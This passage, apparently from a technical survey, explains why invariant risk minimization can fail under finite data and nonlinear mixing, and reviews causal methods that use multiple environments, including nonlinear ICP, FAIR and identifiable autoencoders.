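With finite data, even a perfectly invariant feature has a slightly different relation to Y in each sample. Kamath and colleagues simulate this by taking three two-bit environments with α = 25% and β = 10%, 20% and 30%, and shifting each error rate by at most half a percentage point. The restricted constraint gives the right predictor with the exact rates but the zero predictor with the shifted ones. The three environments give three equations for two weights, and after the shift only zero satisfies them all.

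IRMv1 allows small violations of the constraint, so it works better at moderate λ. On the shifted environments, its solutions stay close to the exact ones until λ passes a threshold, then jump to zero. But if λ is too small, the predictor still depends on the unstable bit. The threshold should rise with the amount of data, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

The shape of the penalty adds to the difficulty. For a single feature X with weight v, the squared derivative is proportional to v²(qv − c)², where q is the average of X² and c is the average of X times Y. This is zero at v = 0 and at the best weight, c/q, but positive in between. A large λ therefore creates a barrier between ignoring a stable feature and using it correctly. Arjovsky and colleagues began training with λ = 1 for between 50 and 250 steps, then raised it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000.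 This lets the network learn some features first, but adds another setting to tune. Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative also biases the penalty upward, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply derivatives from two separate batches of data.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse how features disappear as the penalty grows. In their model, each feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters, as in a small two-layer network. When the weights are small, the IRMv1 penalty is of fourth order in these parameters, which is too weak to stop the model from learning an environment-dependent feature. The penalty shrinks the feature's weight but does not remove the feature at any finite λ. Penalties with a second-order term, such as one that matches average feature values across environments, can remove it completely.

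Higher-order terms also make IRMv1's behaviour irregular, and in simulations its use of the features did not change steadily with λ. Across the methods tested, the penalty began to suppress stable features at a lower strength with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. With little data, there may therefore be no value of λ that suppresses the unstable features and keeps the stable ones.

### When the penalty is worth its cost in data

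*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need. It studies a version of IRMv1 that picks the predictor with the lowest error from a finite set of candidates whose penalty is at most ε. How the two methods' data needs compare depends on why the environments differ.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs changes, and the average of Y given the whole input stays fixed. Both methods then find the right predictor, and for a large set of candidate predictors they need almost the same number of samples, so the penalty brings no benefit.

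If the input contains effects of Y, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased even with unlimited data. The penalized method gets within about √ε of the right weights, and the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε². By this bound, halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. Regardless of sample size, the result also requires the right predictor to be among the candidates and the environments to satisfy a stronger form of linear general position at rank 1. With 50 inputs, that means more than 99 environments. If Y is a polynomial of degree p in the hidden causes, the required number of environments grows as the p-th power of the number of inputs.

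They tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images:

- **Covariate shift.** The colour is linked to the label only through which images enter the dataset. The two methods performed similarly.
- **Effect of the label.** This is the original version, and IRM did much better.
- **Hidden common cause.** The colour depends on whether random noise flipped the label. IRM had an error of 45% and ordinary training 70%, but guessing would give 50%.
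- **A mixture of the last two.** IRM again did much better.

IRM did better in all three cases where the theory predicts an advantage, even with only two training environments. But when there was a hidden common cause, its predictor was almost useless.

### The conflict between error and penalty

Chen, Zhou and colleagues show that sometimes no value of λ leads to the right predictor. They treat the training error and the IRMv1 penalty as two objectives and look for Pareto optimal predictors, those that no other predictor beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. In the two-bit problem with α = 10% and β = 11% and 40%, the true invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal, because the false solution has the same penalty, zero, and a lower average error. Therefore, neither changing λ nor using a better optimizer can make the true predictor the minimum.

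To fix this, they add a third objective, V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the error across environments. The true invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both environments. The false one has losses of about 0.12 and 0.22, so V-REx penalizes it. They prove that, in every two-bit problem of this kind, the predictors that satisfy both penalties are the ones that satisfy the full IRM constraint.

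This depends on the noise in Y being the same in every environment. In the earlier regression example with s = 10 and s = 20, the correct predictor has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx would penalize it.

A third objective also makes tuning harder. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot reach every Pareto optimal predictor, so Chen, Zhou and colleagues use an optimizer, PAIR, that adjusts the weights during training. Following the evaluation procedure of the IRM paper, they obtained these test accuracies, where the modified version has the lower label noise that produces false solutions:

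| Method | Colored MNIST | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, with PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Grayscale model | 72.2% | 86.5% |

V-REx alone accounts for most of the improvement over IRMv1. Combining the penalties with fixed weights was worse than V-REx alone. The adaptive optimizer added about one percentage point.

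They also propose selecting models by training error and the penalties. This raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment of Colored MNIST from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far worse than guessing. When they held out each of the other two environments for testing, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% in one and 65% in the other.

### Recent repairs

Newer work mostly changes how the penalty measures invariance or how strongly it acts. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the IRMv1 penalty can be small in every training environment but large in a new one, so training can produce a representation that relies on environment-dependent features. To address this, it proposes extrapolating beyond the training distributions.

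Another line of work uses total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. It includes *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) and *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to correcting what a model has learned. The latter averages the size of the gradient over many classifiers instead of measuring it only at w = 1. It gives a counterexample in which no fixed λ reaches the best worst-case solution, and proves that a λ that varies with the model's parameters can. Proving that such a λ exists does not by itself show how to find it from the training environments.

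Kamath and colleagues suggest a more direct fix for the linear classifier: compare it with every possible alternative, linear or not, and accept it if its error in each environment is within a small margin of the best alternative's. The margin would allow for sampling noise, and if it were small enough, the wider comparison would exclude the false two-bit solutions. They leave open how to implement this.

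## Why counting environments fails for nonlinear mixtures

In the linear theorems, each new environment imposes equations on a fixed number of weights, so enough varied environments rule out every wrong answer. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend this argument to nonlinear representations by treating each environment's constraint as removing one degree of freedom. They could not formulate a "nonlinear general position" condition that would make the argument work and would almost always hold, and they left the problem open.

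Counting environments fails for nonlinear mixtures because a nonlinear function has no fixed number of coefficients. With 50 inputs, a linear function has 51 coefficients, including the constant, while a polynomial of degree three has 23,426. Counting can still work for polynomials, as in the earlier result of Ahuja and colleagues, but arbitrary functions have no limit on the degree, so no number of equations is sure to be enough.

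Rosenfeld and colleagues write that the degrees-of-freedom intuition "is simply wrong" for nonlinear problems. Their Theorem 6.1 describes a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments, however many there are, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in new environments far from the training ones.

### A predictor that recognizes its training environments

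The theorem uses the same Gaussian model as the linear results, but the mixing function can be nonlinear. A flexible enough representation can still invert it and recover the hidden features. In the simplified version, the environment-dependent features have variance 1 in every environment.

In an environment with mean μₑ, the environment-dependent features of the positive examples are centred on μₑ and those of the negative examples on −μₑ. When the number of these features, dₑ, is large, nearly all examples lie about √dₑ from their centre, or 10 when dₑ = 100. E environments have 2E centres, so 2E balls of radius √(ε·dₑ), one around each centre, together contain almost all the training data when ε is above 1.

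The false predictor has a representation with two rules:

- Inside any ball, output the invariant features and replace the environment-dependent ones with zeros.
- Outside all the balls, output both kinds of feature.

A single linear classifier is applied on top, with the weights that ordinary training would choose. Inside the balls, the environment-dependent features are zero, so the classifier makes the same predictions as the best invariant predictor. Everywhere else, it predicts as an ordinarily trained classifier would. In the cows and camels example, such a predictor would classify an animal by its shape when the background resembles those in the training pictures, but would rely on the background in unfamiliar scenes.

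In the linear case, an extra training environment could rule out a misleading combination of features. Here, it just adds two balls.

The construction works even if the mixing function is linear, because a neural network can represent the balls in that case too. The linear theorems exclude it by allowing only linear representations. That restriction is unsuitable for a nonlinear mixture, which a linear representation generally cannot undo.

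### The four claims

Let p = exp(−dₑ·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8). The theorem makes four claims about the false predictor:

1. Its average gradient penalty in training is of order p²·(c·dₑ + M), where M is the average squared length of the means μₑ and c depends only on ε.
2. It matches the best invariant predictor on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training distribution, and ordinary training on the rest.
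3. Suppose a new environment's mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√dₑ from every training mean and from every mirror image −μₑ. The false predictor then matches ordinary training on at least a fraction 1 − q of the new environment, where q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π).
4. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough in the new environment, its error rate there is above 0.975 − q.

With dₑ = 100 and ε = 2, the balls have radius 14.1 and p is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. A training set of 60,000 examples would probably contain no point outside the balls. The false predictor and the invariant one would then have the same training error and penalty, so the training data could not be used to tell them apart. At dₑ = 200, at most about one point in 70 billion falls outside.

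With unlimited data, some points fall outside, and only these contribute to the penalty. The derivative is then of order p, and its square is of order p². Any reduction in training error from using the extra features is of order p. So if the ordinary classifier is more accurate on the outside points, then for a fixed penalty weight λ and small enough p, the false predictor has a better IRMv1 objective than the invariant one.

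The bounds do not guarantee this at dₑ = 100 for every λ in use. If the means have squared length 100, the proof's bound on the penalty is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. At λ = 1,000,000, the largest value in the original experiments, the bound on the weighted penalty is about 0.03, far more than the predictor could gain on four points in a million.

V-REx, which penalizes differences in error between environments, does not exclude the false predictor either. The false predictor's error rate can differ between training environments only because of points outside the balls, so the variance of its error rate is at most p²/4.

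For the third claim, 10 environments and δ = 3 make q about 0.0005. The false predictor then matches ordinary training on more than 99.9% of points from any environment whose mean lies about 44 standard deviations from every training mean and its mirror image. The proof requires more distance than necessary because it uses a standard deviation of √dₑ, or 10, for the new points along the line towards a ball, while the model's value is 1. With this correction, a distance of about 18 standard deviations is enough for the same 99.9%.

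A distance of 18 is not extreme in 100 dimensions, because shifting every feature by 1.8 standard deviations produces it. If the environments' means are themselves random, with variance 1 in each direction, two means are typically only 14 apart. Even then, with 10 training environments, more than 90% of a new environment's points fall outside the balls on average. Whether this does any harm depends on how well a model trained in the ordinary way predicts at those points.

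The fourth claim needs further conditions. The weights from ordinary training must be reasonably predictive in every training environment, and the new mean must be a sufficiently large negative combination of the training means while still being far from every ball. An exact reversal of one training environment does not qualify, because its mean, −μₑ, is the centre of a ball, where the false predictor would ignore the environment-dependent features and do well. But if all the training means are close to a vector m of length 15, an environment with mean −5m is about 60 from the nearest mirror image −μₑ, and the false predictor would get almost every example wrong. By the corrected calculation, −2.5m is already far enough.

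### Overlap between environments

The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. To reach it, a network would have to learn the invariant features, learn where the training data lie, and suppress the other features only in that region. The data barely favor or disfavor this solution, so the outcome depends on which functions the network can represent and which of them the optimizer tends to find.

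The theorem also concerns IRM with a finite penalty. The false predictor slightly violates the exact IRM constraint, so it is not a counterexample to exact IRM. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves, under its own assumptions, that exact IRM over continuous functions minimizes the worst-case error.

The theorem holds however much the training environments overlap with each other, even if they coincide, but the new environment must be far from all of them. Kamath and colleagues are therefore partly right to object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation "memorize" them.

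Many problems do not meet that condition. In Colored MNIST, training and testing use the same two colours, red and green, and only their frequencies change, so a representation cannot use colour to detect a new environment. The earlier example with two environment-dependent features, whose means were (1, 0) and (0, 1), is similar because in two dimensions, a ball that leaves out only 4 points in a million has a radius of 5, which also covers nearly every point from an environment with mean (−1, 0).

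With many features, though, it can be normal for environments not to overlap. Two environments 18 standard deviations apart share practically no points, even if each feature has shifted by at most 1.8 standard deviations. Pictures from fixed wildlife cameras are probably like this, since each camera records its own background.

A lack of overlap among the training environments is a separate problem, even for the exact constraint, which compares environments only at feature values they share. If no input occurs in two environments, a representation that keeps the whole input satisfies the constraint, because an unrestricted classifier can use the best rule for each environment separately. The constraint then doesn't require IRM to discard anything, however many environments there are. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can improve on ordinary training only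 when the environments overlap substantially.

### What training finds

Later work has examined the solutions that training reaches. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine methods, most of them based on penalties, on Colored MNIST. All nine failed from a random start at each of five penalty weights, even though the experimenters used the test results to choose the weight and stopping point. Starting with ordinary training helped, but the result depended heavily on how long that phase lasted, and making it too long could lower final accuracy by more than 20%.

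Zhang and colleagues then started six of the methods from a network that already had the right answer, having been trained on images without the misleading colours. Further training made the network rely more on colour, even with the largest penalty weight. They suggest two possible reasons: the constraints may have false solutions, or the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraints. The ball construction does not apply to two colours, so this experiment is evidence of a different failure with a similar result.

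In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study a linear model with many more dimensions than examples. It has one invariant direction and one environment-dependent direction, whose strength θ differs between two training environments. They prove that, for suitable settings of the model, any learned classifier that fits the training data perfectly, with a positive margin, has, with probability at least 99%, an error of 50% or more for some θ between −1 and 1.

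An invariant classifier that fits the data exists in this model, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from others that fit equally well. With so many dimensions, the useful part of a learned classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples. Fitting every example requires giving enough weight to those from the larger environment, which also adds the unstable direction to the classifier.

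In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and similar methods beat ordinary training when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ordinary training.

The IRMv1 penalty barely constrains which features a network uses once the network has memorized its training labels. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that the penalty's squared derivative in each environment is at most 2L times the total training error, where L limits how fast the derivative can change. If L = 1 and the training error is 0.001, the penalty is at most 0.002, whichever features the network uses. One response is Bayesian IRM, which accounts for the uncertainty of the data to reduce overfitting when data are scarce, according to *Towards Understanding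 Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024).

Wald and colleagues instead impose invariance on a much smaller problem. They split the data, train one classifier per environment on the first part, and use the second part only to choose how to weight the two classifiers. The weights must give positive examples the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in one environment and −0.5 in the other, giving the second classifier twice the weight of the first cancels the unstable direction. They prove that this method finds a nearly invariant classifier in the same model where every classifier that fits the data perfectly fails.

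Training can also favour the invariant solution without a penalty term. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) study matrix sensing in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, where the target depends on a fixed matrix plus another that changes between environments. They prove that gradient descent with large steps recovers the fixed matrix if each batch comes from a single environment. If batches mix environments, it also learns the average of the changing matrix.

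Each training step multiplies a feature's small weight by a factor that depends on the batch. Suppose the factor for an unstable feature is 1.9 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. Batches that mix the two environments give a factor of about 1.1 every time, so the weight grows. Batches that alternate between them multiply the weight by 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 over two steps, so it shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the unstable part to vary a lot relative to its average, a step size within a certain range, and stopping at the right time. It also assumes that the target is a linear function of the input, so the result does not cover nonlinear mixtures.

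None of these papers tests whether a trained network behaves invariantly near its training environments and like an ordinarily trained network elsewhere, so it remains open how often gradient descent finds solutions like the one in Theorem 6.1.

### Covering the possible environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, without further restrictions, success in new environments is guaranteed only if the training environments come close to covering all the possible ones. In high dimensions this is impractical unless the environments vary in a structured way. With dₑ = 100 and ε = 2, a new environment has about half its points outside a given ball when its mean is 10 from the centre. If the possible means fill a region of radius 20, covering it takes at least 2^100 balls of radius 10, or about 10^30, and each training environment supplies only two balls. The linear theorem requires only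 101 environments for the same number of features. If all the possible means lie on a short line, a handful of environments can cover it, but they must be spread along it. The earlier continuity example from Kamath and colleagues showed that a feature can be stable throughout the training range and change just outside it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training or worst-case training to do as well as IRM when the training environments cover nearly all the possible ones. They do not prove this, and the claim is more convincing for worst-case training. If every possible environment resembles one in the training set, a predictor with low error in all the training environments should also have low error in new ones. But if nine tenths of the data come from environments with the same misleading correlation, a predictor from ordinary training can still rely on that correlation and fail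 in the other environments.

Restricting the functions a method can learn makes a finite count possible again. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) studies how many randomly drawn environments are enough to learn a predictor that performs reasonably well across a whole family of them. That number depends on a measure of the function class that is closely tied to its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Any class that is learnable in the standard sense, from a single source of data, is also learnable in this multi-environment sense. The class of all predictors built from any number of balls has an infinite VC dimension, so this guarantee does not cover it.

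Restrictions on how the data arise can serve the same purpose. Zhou and colleagues' environment count relies on a linear-Gaussian model. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows a very general mixing function but needs conditions on how third derivatives differ between environments.

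## Assumptions that can replace linearity

"Nonlinear" can describe two different problems. In the first, the candidate causes are observed, but the shape of their effects on Y is unknown. Two or three environments can then be enough for any number of variables. In the second, the causes are hidden, and the analyst observes only the output of a nonlinear function that mixes them. The best-known guarantees for this problem require at least one environment per hidden variable, as well as strong assumptions about how those variables are distributed.

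### Testing observed variables without a linear model

Peters and colleagues had already stated a nonlinear version of ICP's condition, which requires the distribution of Y given the chosen variables to be the same in every environment, at every value that occurs there. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) developed a method for testing this condition in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*. They treat the environment as a variable, E, and test whether Y is independent of E given each subset of columns. The rest is the same as in linear ICP, including the guarantee against false causal claims, which holds provided the test rarely rejects the true causes.

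One of their examples shows why a linear test is risky. Let X1 have a different mean in each environment, and let

- Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise
- X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + noise

where both noise terms have variance 0.5. Substituting for Y gives X2 = X1² + the noise in Y + the noise in X2. The two noise terms have equal variance, so the best guess of the noise in Y is half of X2 − X1². The best prediction of Y from both variables is therefore X1 + 0.5·X1² + 0.5·(X2 − X1²), which simplifies to X1 + 0.5·X2. The curved parts cancel, and a linear regression on both variables has the same weights and residuals in every environment. The slope on X1 alone is 1 plus the mean of X1, so it changes. With unlimited data, linear ICP keeps only {X1, X2} and reports X2, an effect of Y, as a cause. A valid nonlinear test also keeps {X1}, so the intersection is correct.

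The main difficulty is finding a valid nonlinear test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a proof that no test of conditional independence can limit false rejections for every distribution and still detect any dependence. They compared six kinds of test, each with its own assumptions. The one that performed most consistently fits a single nonlinear model to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments. This test can miss a relation that changes sign between environments. For example, if Y is 2X + noise in one environment and −X + noise in another of equal size, and X has the same distribution in both, symmetric around zero, the pooled line has slope 0.5. The residuals are then 1.5X + noise and −1.5X + noise, which have the same distribution. Checking whether the residuals correlate with X within each environment would reveal the change.

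In simulations on a six-variable graph, the tests kept the average rate of false claims within about 5% but missed many causes. Each result's score was the number of variables in both the reported and true sets of causes, divided by the number in at least one of them. The average score reached about a third for a target with one cause and only about a tenth for a target with three. For one target, increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made the results worse, because small errors in the fitted model became statistically significant and the test rejected the true causes more often.

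They also applied the method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine candidate predictors. At a level of 10%, three sets passed:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita.

No variable appears in all three sets, so ICP returns no variables. But every set contains one of the two child mortality rates, which are so highly correlated that either can replace the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues report the pair as a "defining set", meaning that, with 90% confidence, at least one of the two is a direct cause. That confidence assumes that all the causes were measured and that continents affect fertility only through the measured predictors. Both assumptions are debatable. When they left out each continent in turn, intervals designed to cover 80% of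 the changes in fertility covered 88%. Intervals from a random forest, a standard prediction method, covered 61%.

### Neural networks that look for predictable errors

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, replace the tests with neural networks. Their method, FAIR, extends EILLS, the linear method of Fan and colleagues. One network, g, predicts Y from a subset of the variables. For each environment, another network, fₑ, tries to predict the error of g from the same subset. The objective is to minimize over g, and maximize over every fₑ,

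Σₑ E[(Y − g)²] + γ Σₑ E[(Y − g)·fₑ − fₑ²/2].

The best fₑ is the average error of g given the variables g uses, so the penalty is half the average square of this conditional error. The penalty is zero only if g equals the average of Y given those variables in every environment. The networks fₑ can take only the variables g uses as inputs, for the same reason that EILLS exempts unused variables from its penalty.

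The identification condition also resembles that of EILLS. If adding some set of variables to the causes would bias the pooled regression, the average of Y given that set must differ between at least two environments. When this holds and γ is large enough, the error of g eventually shrinks as fast as if the analyst had known the causes, however complicated the other variables' relation to Y is. This result applies to the exact solution, which Gu and colleagues' training method may not find. They use gradient descent with random switches that turn variables on and off and gradually settle.

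They also work out which interventions make the condition hold when there are no hidden common causes and no exact cancellations. It is enough to intervene, in at least one environment, on each direct effect of Y that has no other direct effect of Y among its direct or indirect causes. Except in degenerate cases, these interventions are also necessary. For example, if Y affects X6, X7 and X8, and X7 also affects X8, interventions on X6 and X7 are enough. A set that contains X7 is unstable because X7's equation has changed. A set that contains X8 but not X7 is also unstable, because the change to X7 alters how X8 relates to Y. Both interventions can be made in one environment, so two environments are enough in total, and neither needs to disturb the causes of Y.

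Knowing that the causal relation is linear can further reduce the number of environments needed, to one. Suppose Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y³ + noise. The analyst restricts g to linear functions but lets the error-predicting network be nonlinear. The average of Y given X2, or given both X1 and X2, is nonlinear, so any linear g that uses X2 makes errors that the network can predict, while g = X1 leaves only noise. If every equation were linear with Gaussian noise, the regression of Y on X2 would also be linear, and one environment would not be enough.

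### Three environments for a whole causal graph

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can identify the entire causal graph of the observed variables, for nonlinear equations and any noise distribution. An earlier 2026 result by Montagna needed Gaussian noise. The new theorem has these conditions:

- The graph has no cycles, and no hidden variable affects two observed ones.
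- The function from the noise terms to the observed variables is smooth, with a smooth inverse, and is the same in every environment.
- Every noise term has a positive density everywhere, and no exact cancellation hides a dependence between variables.
- The noise of every variable changes distribution between environments. For variables that have effects, the changes in the two auxiliary environments must also not line up in a way that hides those effects.

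The proof involves finding a variable that doesn't cause any of the others. The log-density of the data is the sum of the log-densities of the noise terms, plus a term that depends only on the equations. That term is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's log-density from another's removes it.

If one variable changes value while the others stay fixed, its own noise term must change, and so must the noise terms of its effects, if it has any. For a variable with no effects, the ratio of the slopes of two log-density differences, one for each auxiliary environment, therefore depends only on that variable's noise term. The ratio is then independent of all the other variables, which an analyst can test. Removing that variable and repeating the test gives the causal order, and then the graph.

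For example, let X1 = S1 and X2 = X1 + S2, where S1 and S2 are Gaussian noise terms with mean zero and variance 1 in the base environment. In the first auxiliary environment the variances are 1/2 and 1/3, and in the second they are 1/3 and 1/2. The slopes are:

| Variable changed | Base minus first auxiliary | Base minus second auxiliary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | S1 − 2·S2 | 2·S1 − S2 | varies with both noise terms |
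| X2 | 2·S2 | S2 | always 2 |

The ratio for X2 is constant, and so independent of X1, while the ratio for X1 depends on X2, so X2 is the effect. If instead both variances were 1/2 in one auxiliary environment and 1/3 in the other, both ratios would always be 1/2. Those environments only rescale the whole covariance matrix, and a model in which X2 causes X1 would fit them equally well. The theorem's last condition excludes such cases.

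The same condition requires the noise in Y to change, while ICP requires it to stay fixed, so an analyst cannot apply both guarantees to the same set of environments.

The small number of environments doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, because those concern features hidden in a mixture. Here each variable has its own column, and the absence of cycles guarantees that at least one variable affects none of the others. Mixing destroys this structure. If the analyst saw only P1 = X1 + X2 and P2 = X1 + 2·X2, changing either one would change both noise terms, and the procedure could not find a starting point. Observed variables already required few environments in the linear case, where two well-chosen ones can be enough for ICP. The theorem also uses more of the data than IRM, which takes a few equations about average errors from each environment, while this proof compares slopes of the density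 at every point.

Estimating those slopes from finite data is difficult. Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm based on the proof on simulated graphs, with three environments of 3,000 samples each. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the causal links in graphs with 3 variables and about 30% in graphs with 20, while a random order would rule out about half. Standard methods that use a single environment did no better than random. The algorithm did not clearly improve with five or seven environments. Montagna and Locatello describe it mainly as a check on the theory and have not tested it on real data.

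### Why unrestricted mixing hides the causes

When the variables are hidden, the distribution of the inputs cannot determine them without further assumptions, however much data there is. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. If the hidden variables are independent Gaussians with equal variances, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, and a second mixing function can undo the rotation before producing the input. The two models then produce the same distribution of inputs but assign different hidden variables to each input. The paper also proves that a similar substitution exists for any fixed distribution of the hidden variables.

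Requiring a stable prediction of Y in many environments is not enough to identify the hidden variables behind the input. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, study a predictor whose first part recovers hidden variables from the input and whose second part predicts Y from them. The second part can undo any invertible change to the first part's output, so the predictions stay the same in every environment.

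A linear causal equation still leaves too much freedom. Let Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, and define two new variables:

- A = Z1 + (Z1 + Z2)²
- B = Z2 − (Z1 + Z2)²

A + B equals Z1 + Z2, so Y is the same linear function of the new variables as of the old ones. The change is invertible because A + B determines the square that was added and subtracted. A method that selects representations only by how well and how stably they predict Y cannot distinguish A and B from the true causes.

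### Modelling how the hidden variables change

The identifiable variational autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues relies on assumptions about the distribution of the hidden variables. A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that infers hidden variables from an input and one that rebuilds the input from them. In the identifiable version, the hidden variables' distribution depends on an extra observed quantity, u, such as the environment, a class label or a time period. Given u, the n hidden variables must be independent, and each must follow a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The parameters of these distributions can vary with u, but the mixing function must stay the same and never map two different sets of hidden values to the same input.

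The counting of equations that failed for IRM works here. As in the theorem of Montagna and Locatello, the term for the mixing function cancels when one log-density is subtracted from another:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = (λ(u) − λ(u₀))·T(z) + constant.

T(z) lists k known functions of each of the n hidden variables, and λ(u) lists the matching parameters. A Gaussian with a changing mean and variance has k = 2, with the functions z and z². Each value of u after the first adds one linear equation in the nk entries of T(z). With nk + 1 values of u whose parameters differ in enough directions, these equations determine T(z) up to a linear transformation and a constant. Ten hidden variables need 11 values of u if k = 1 and 21 if k = 2.

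Under further smoothness conditions, the only ambiguity left is usually the order of the hidden variables and a separate transformation of each one. An important exception is Gaussian variables whose means change across environments but whose variances don't, because any rotation of them fits the data equally well.

Recovering the features up to a linear mixture can be enough for prediction, because the linear guarantees can then apply. One example is the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues with one invariant feature, nine environment-dependent ones, all variances equal to 1 and a nonlinear mixing function. If u is the combination of label and environment, ten environments in general position give 20 combinations. Their means span all ten dimensions, so the theorem recovers the features up to a linear mixture. Ten is also the number of environments the linear IRM theorem needs to remove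 nine environment-dependent features.

This guarantee is consistent with the earlier result that IRM can fail on nonlinear mixtures with any number of environments, because the autoencoder models the distribution of the whole input, while IRM uses only prediction errors. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows that distribution exactly, even in regions that training data almost never reach. With finite data, a flexible network can still learn the wrong inverse in those regions, which is where inputs from a very different environment would fall.

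The theorem also requires every hidden variable to respond to u in enough independent ways. If the example had two invariant features with fixed class means, their means would always move together, the equations would no longer determine all the entries of T(z), and the theorem would not apply. Features this stable are the easiest for methods that compare class means, but they provide too little variation for this one.

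In a simulation with five hidden variables, 40 time periods and 1,000 samples per period, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 95% with the true ones, while three other autoencoders failed to recover them. Theorem 1 would require at most 11 periods for this problem. The theorem does not give the number of samples needed per period, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also points out. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result also covered discrete inputs, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

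### From hidden variables to an invariant predictor

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) use this approach to build an invariant predictor in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*. They first train an autoencoder in which the distribution of the hidden variables depends on both Y and the environment. They then identify which recovered variables are direct causes of Y by comparing the causal graphs that could have produced the data. Finally, they train a predictor only on those causes. This avoids learning the representation and the classifier together, as IRM does, which is difficult.

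Lu and colleagues had to drop the requirement that the hidden variables be independent given u, because causes of the same target usually aren't. If Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, with all three terms independent and of variance 1, then Z1 and Z2 have a correlation of −0.5 once Y is known, because a high value of one makes a high value of the other less necessary to explain Y. They therefore allow a general exponential family, in which the hidden variables can depend on each other. They still assume that the hidden variables generate the input in the same way everywhere, that the relation between Y and its causes is stable, and that there are no unobserved common causes.

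The extra freedom makes the problem harder. A Gaussian distribution of ten variables with unrestricted correlations has 65 parameters: 10 means, 10 variances and 45 covariances. The same equation counting then suggests that 66 combinations of label and environment are needed, or 33 environments for a two-class label. Even 33 environments would not separate the individual variables, because any linear mixture of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. Identifying the causes requires a narrower family of distributions or a further step that uses the stability of Y.

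### Interventions on hidden variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden variables and the causal graph connecting them. Many of its theorems assume that each environment results from an intervention on a single hidden variable, although the analyst may not know which one. A perfect intervention removes the variable's dependence on its causes, while a soft one changes the equation that determines the variable but can leave that dependence in place.

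*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) studies hidden variables that follow linear equations and are mixed linearly. It proves that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, together with data without interventions, is enough to recover the variables up to their order and scale. If one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the same data. Soft interventions reveal only which variables come before which others in the graph, not every direct link.

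This follows from the form of the inverse covariance matrix, which is a sum with one term per equation. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's term. Subtracting the inverse matrices of two environments therefore removes all the other terms and leaves a matrix of rank one or two, which indicates which equation changed. If an equation never changes, its term cancels in every such subtraction, so the differences don't reveal it.

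*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes linear equations with Gaussian noise between the hidden variables, but allows almost any invertible mixing function. It still requires one intervention per variable, and perfect interventions again leave only the variables' order and scale undetermined. As before, the mixing function cancels from the difference between two log-densities. Because the hidden variables are Gaussian, this difference is a quadratic function of them. With enough of these functions, any two solutions must be linear transformations of each other, so the remaining problem resembles the case of linear mixing.

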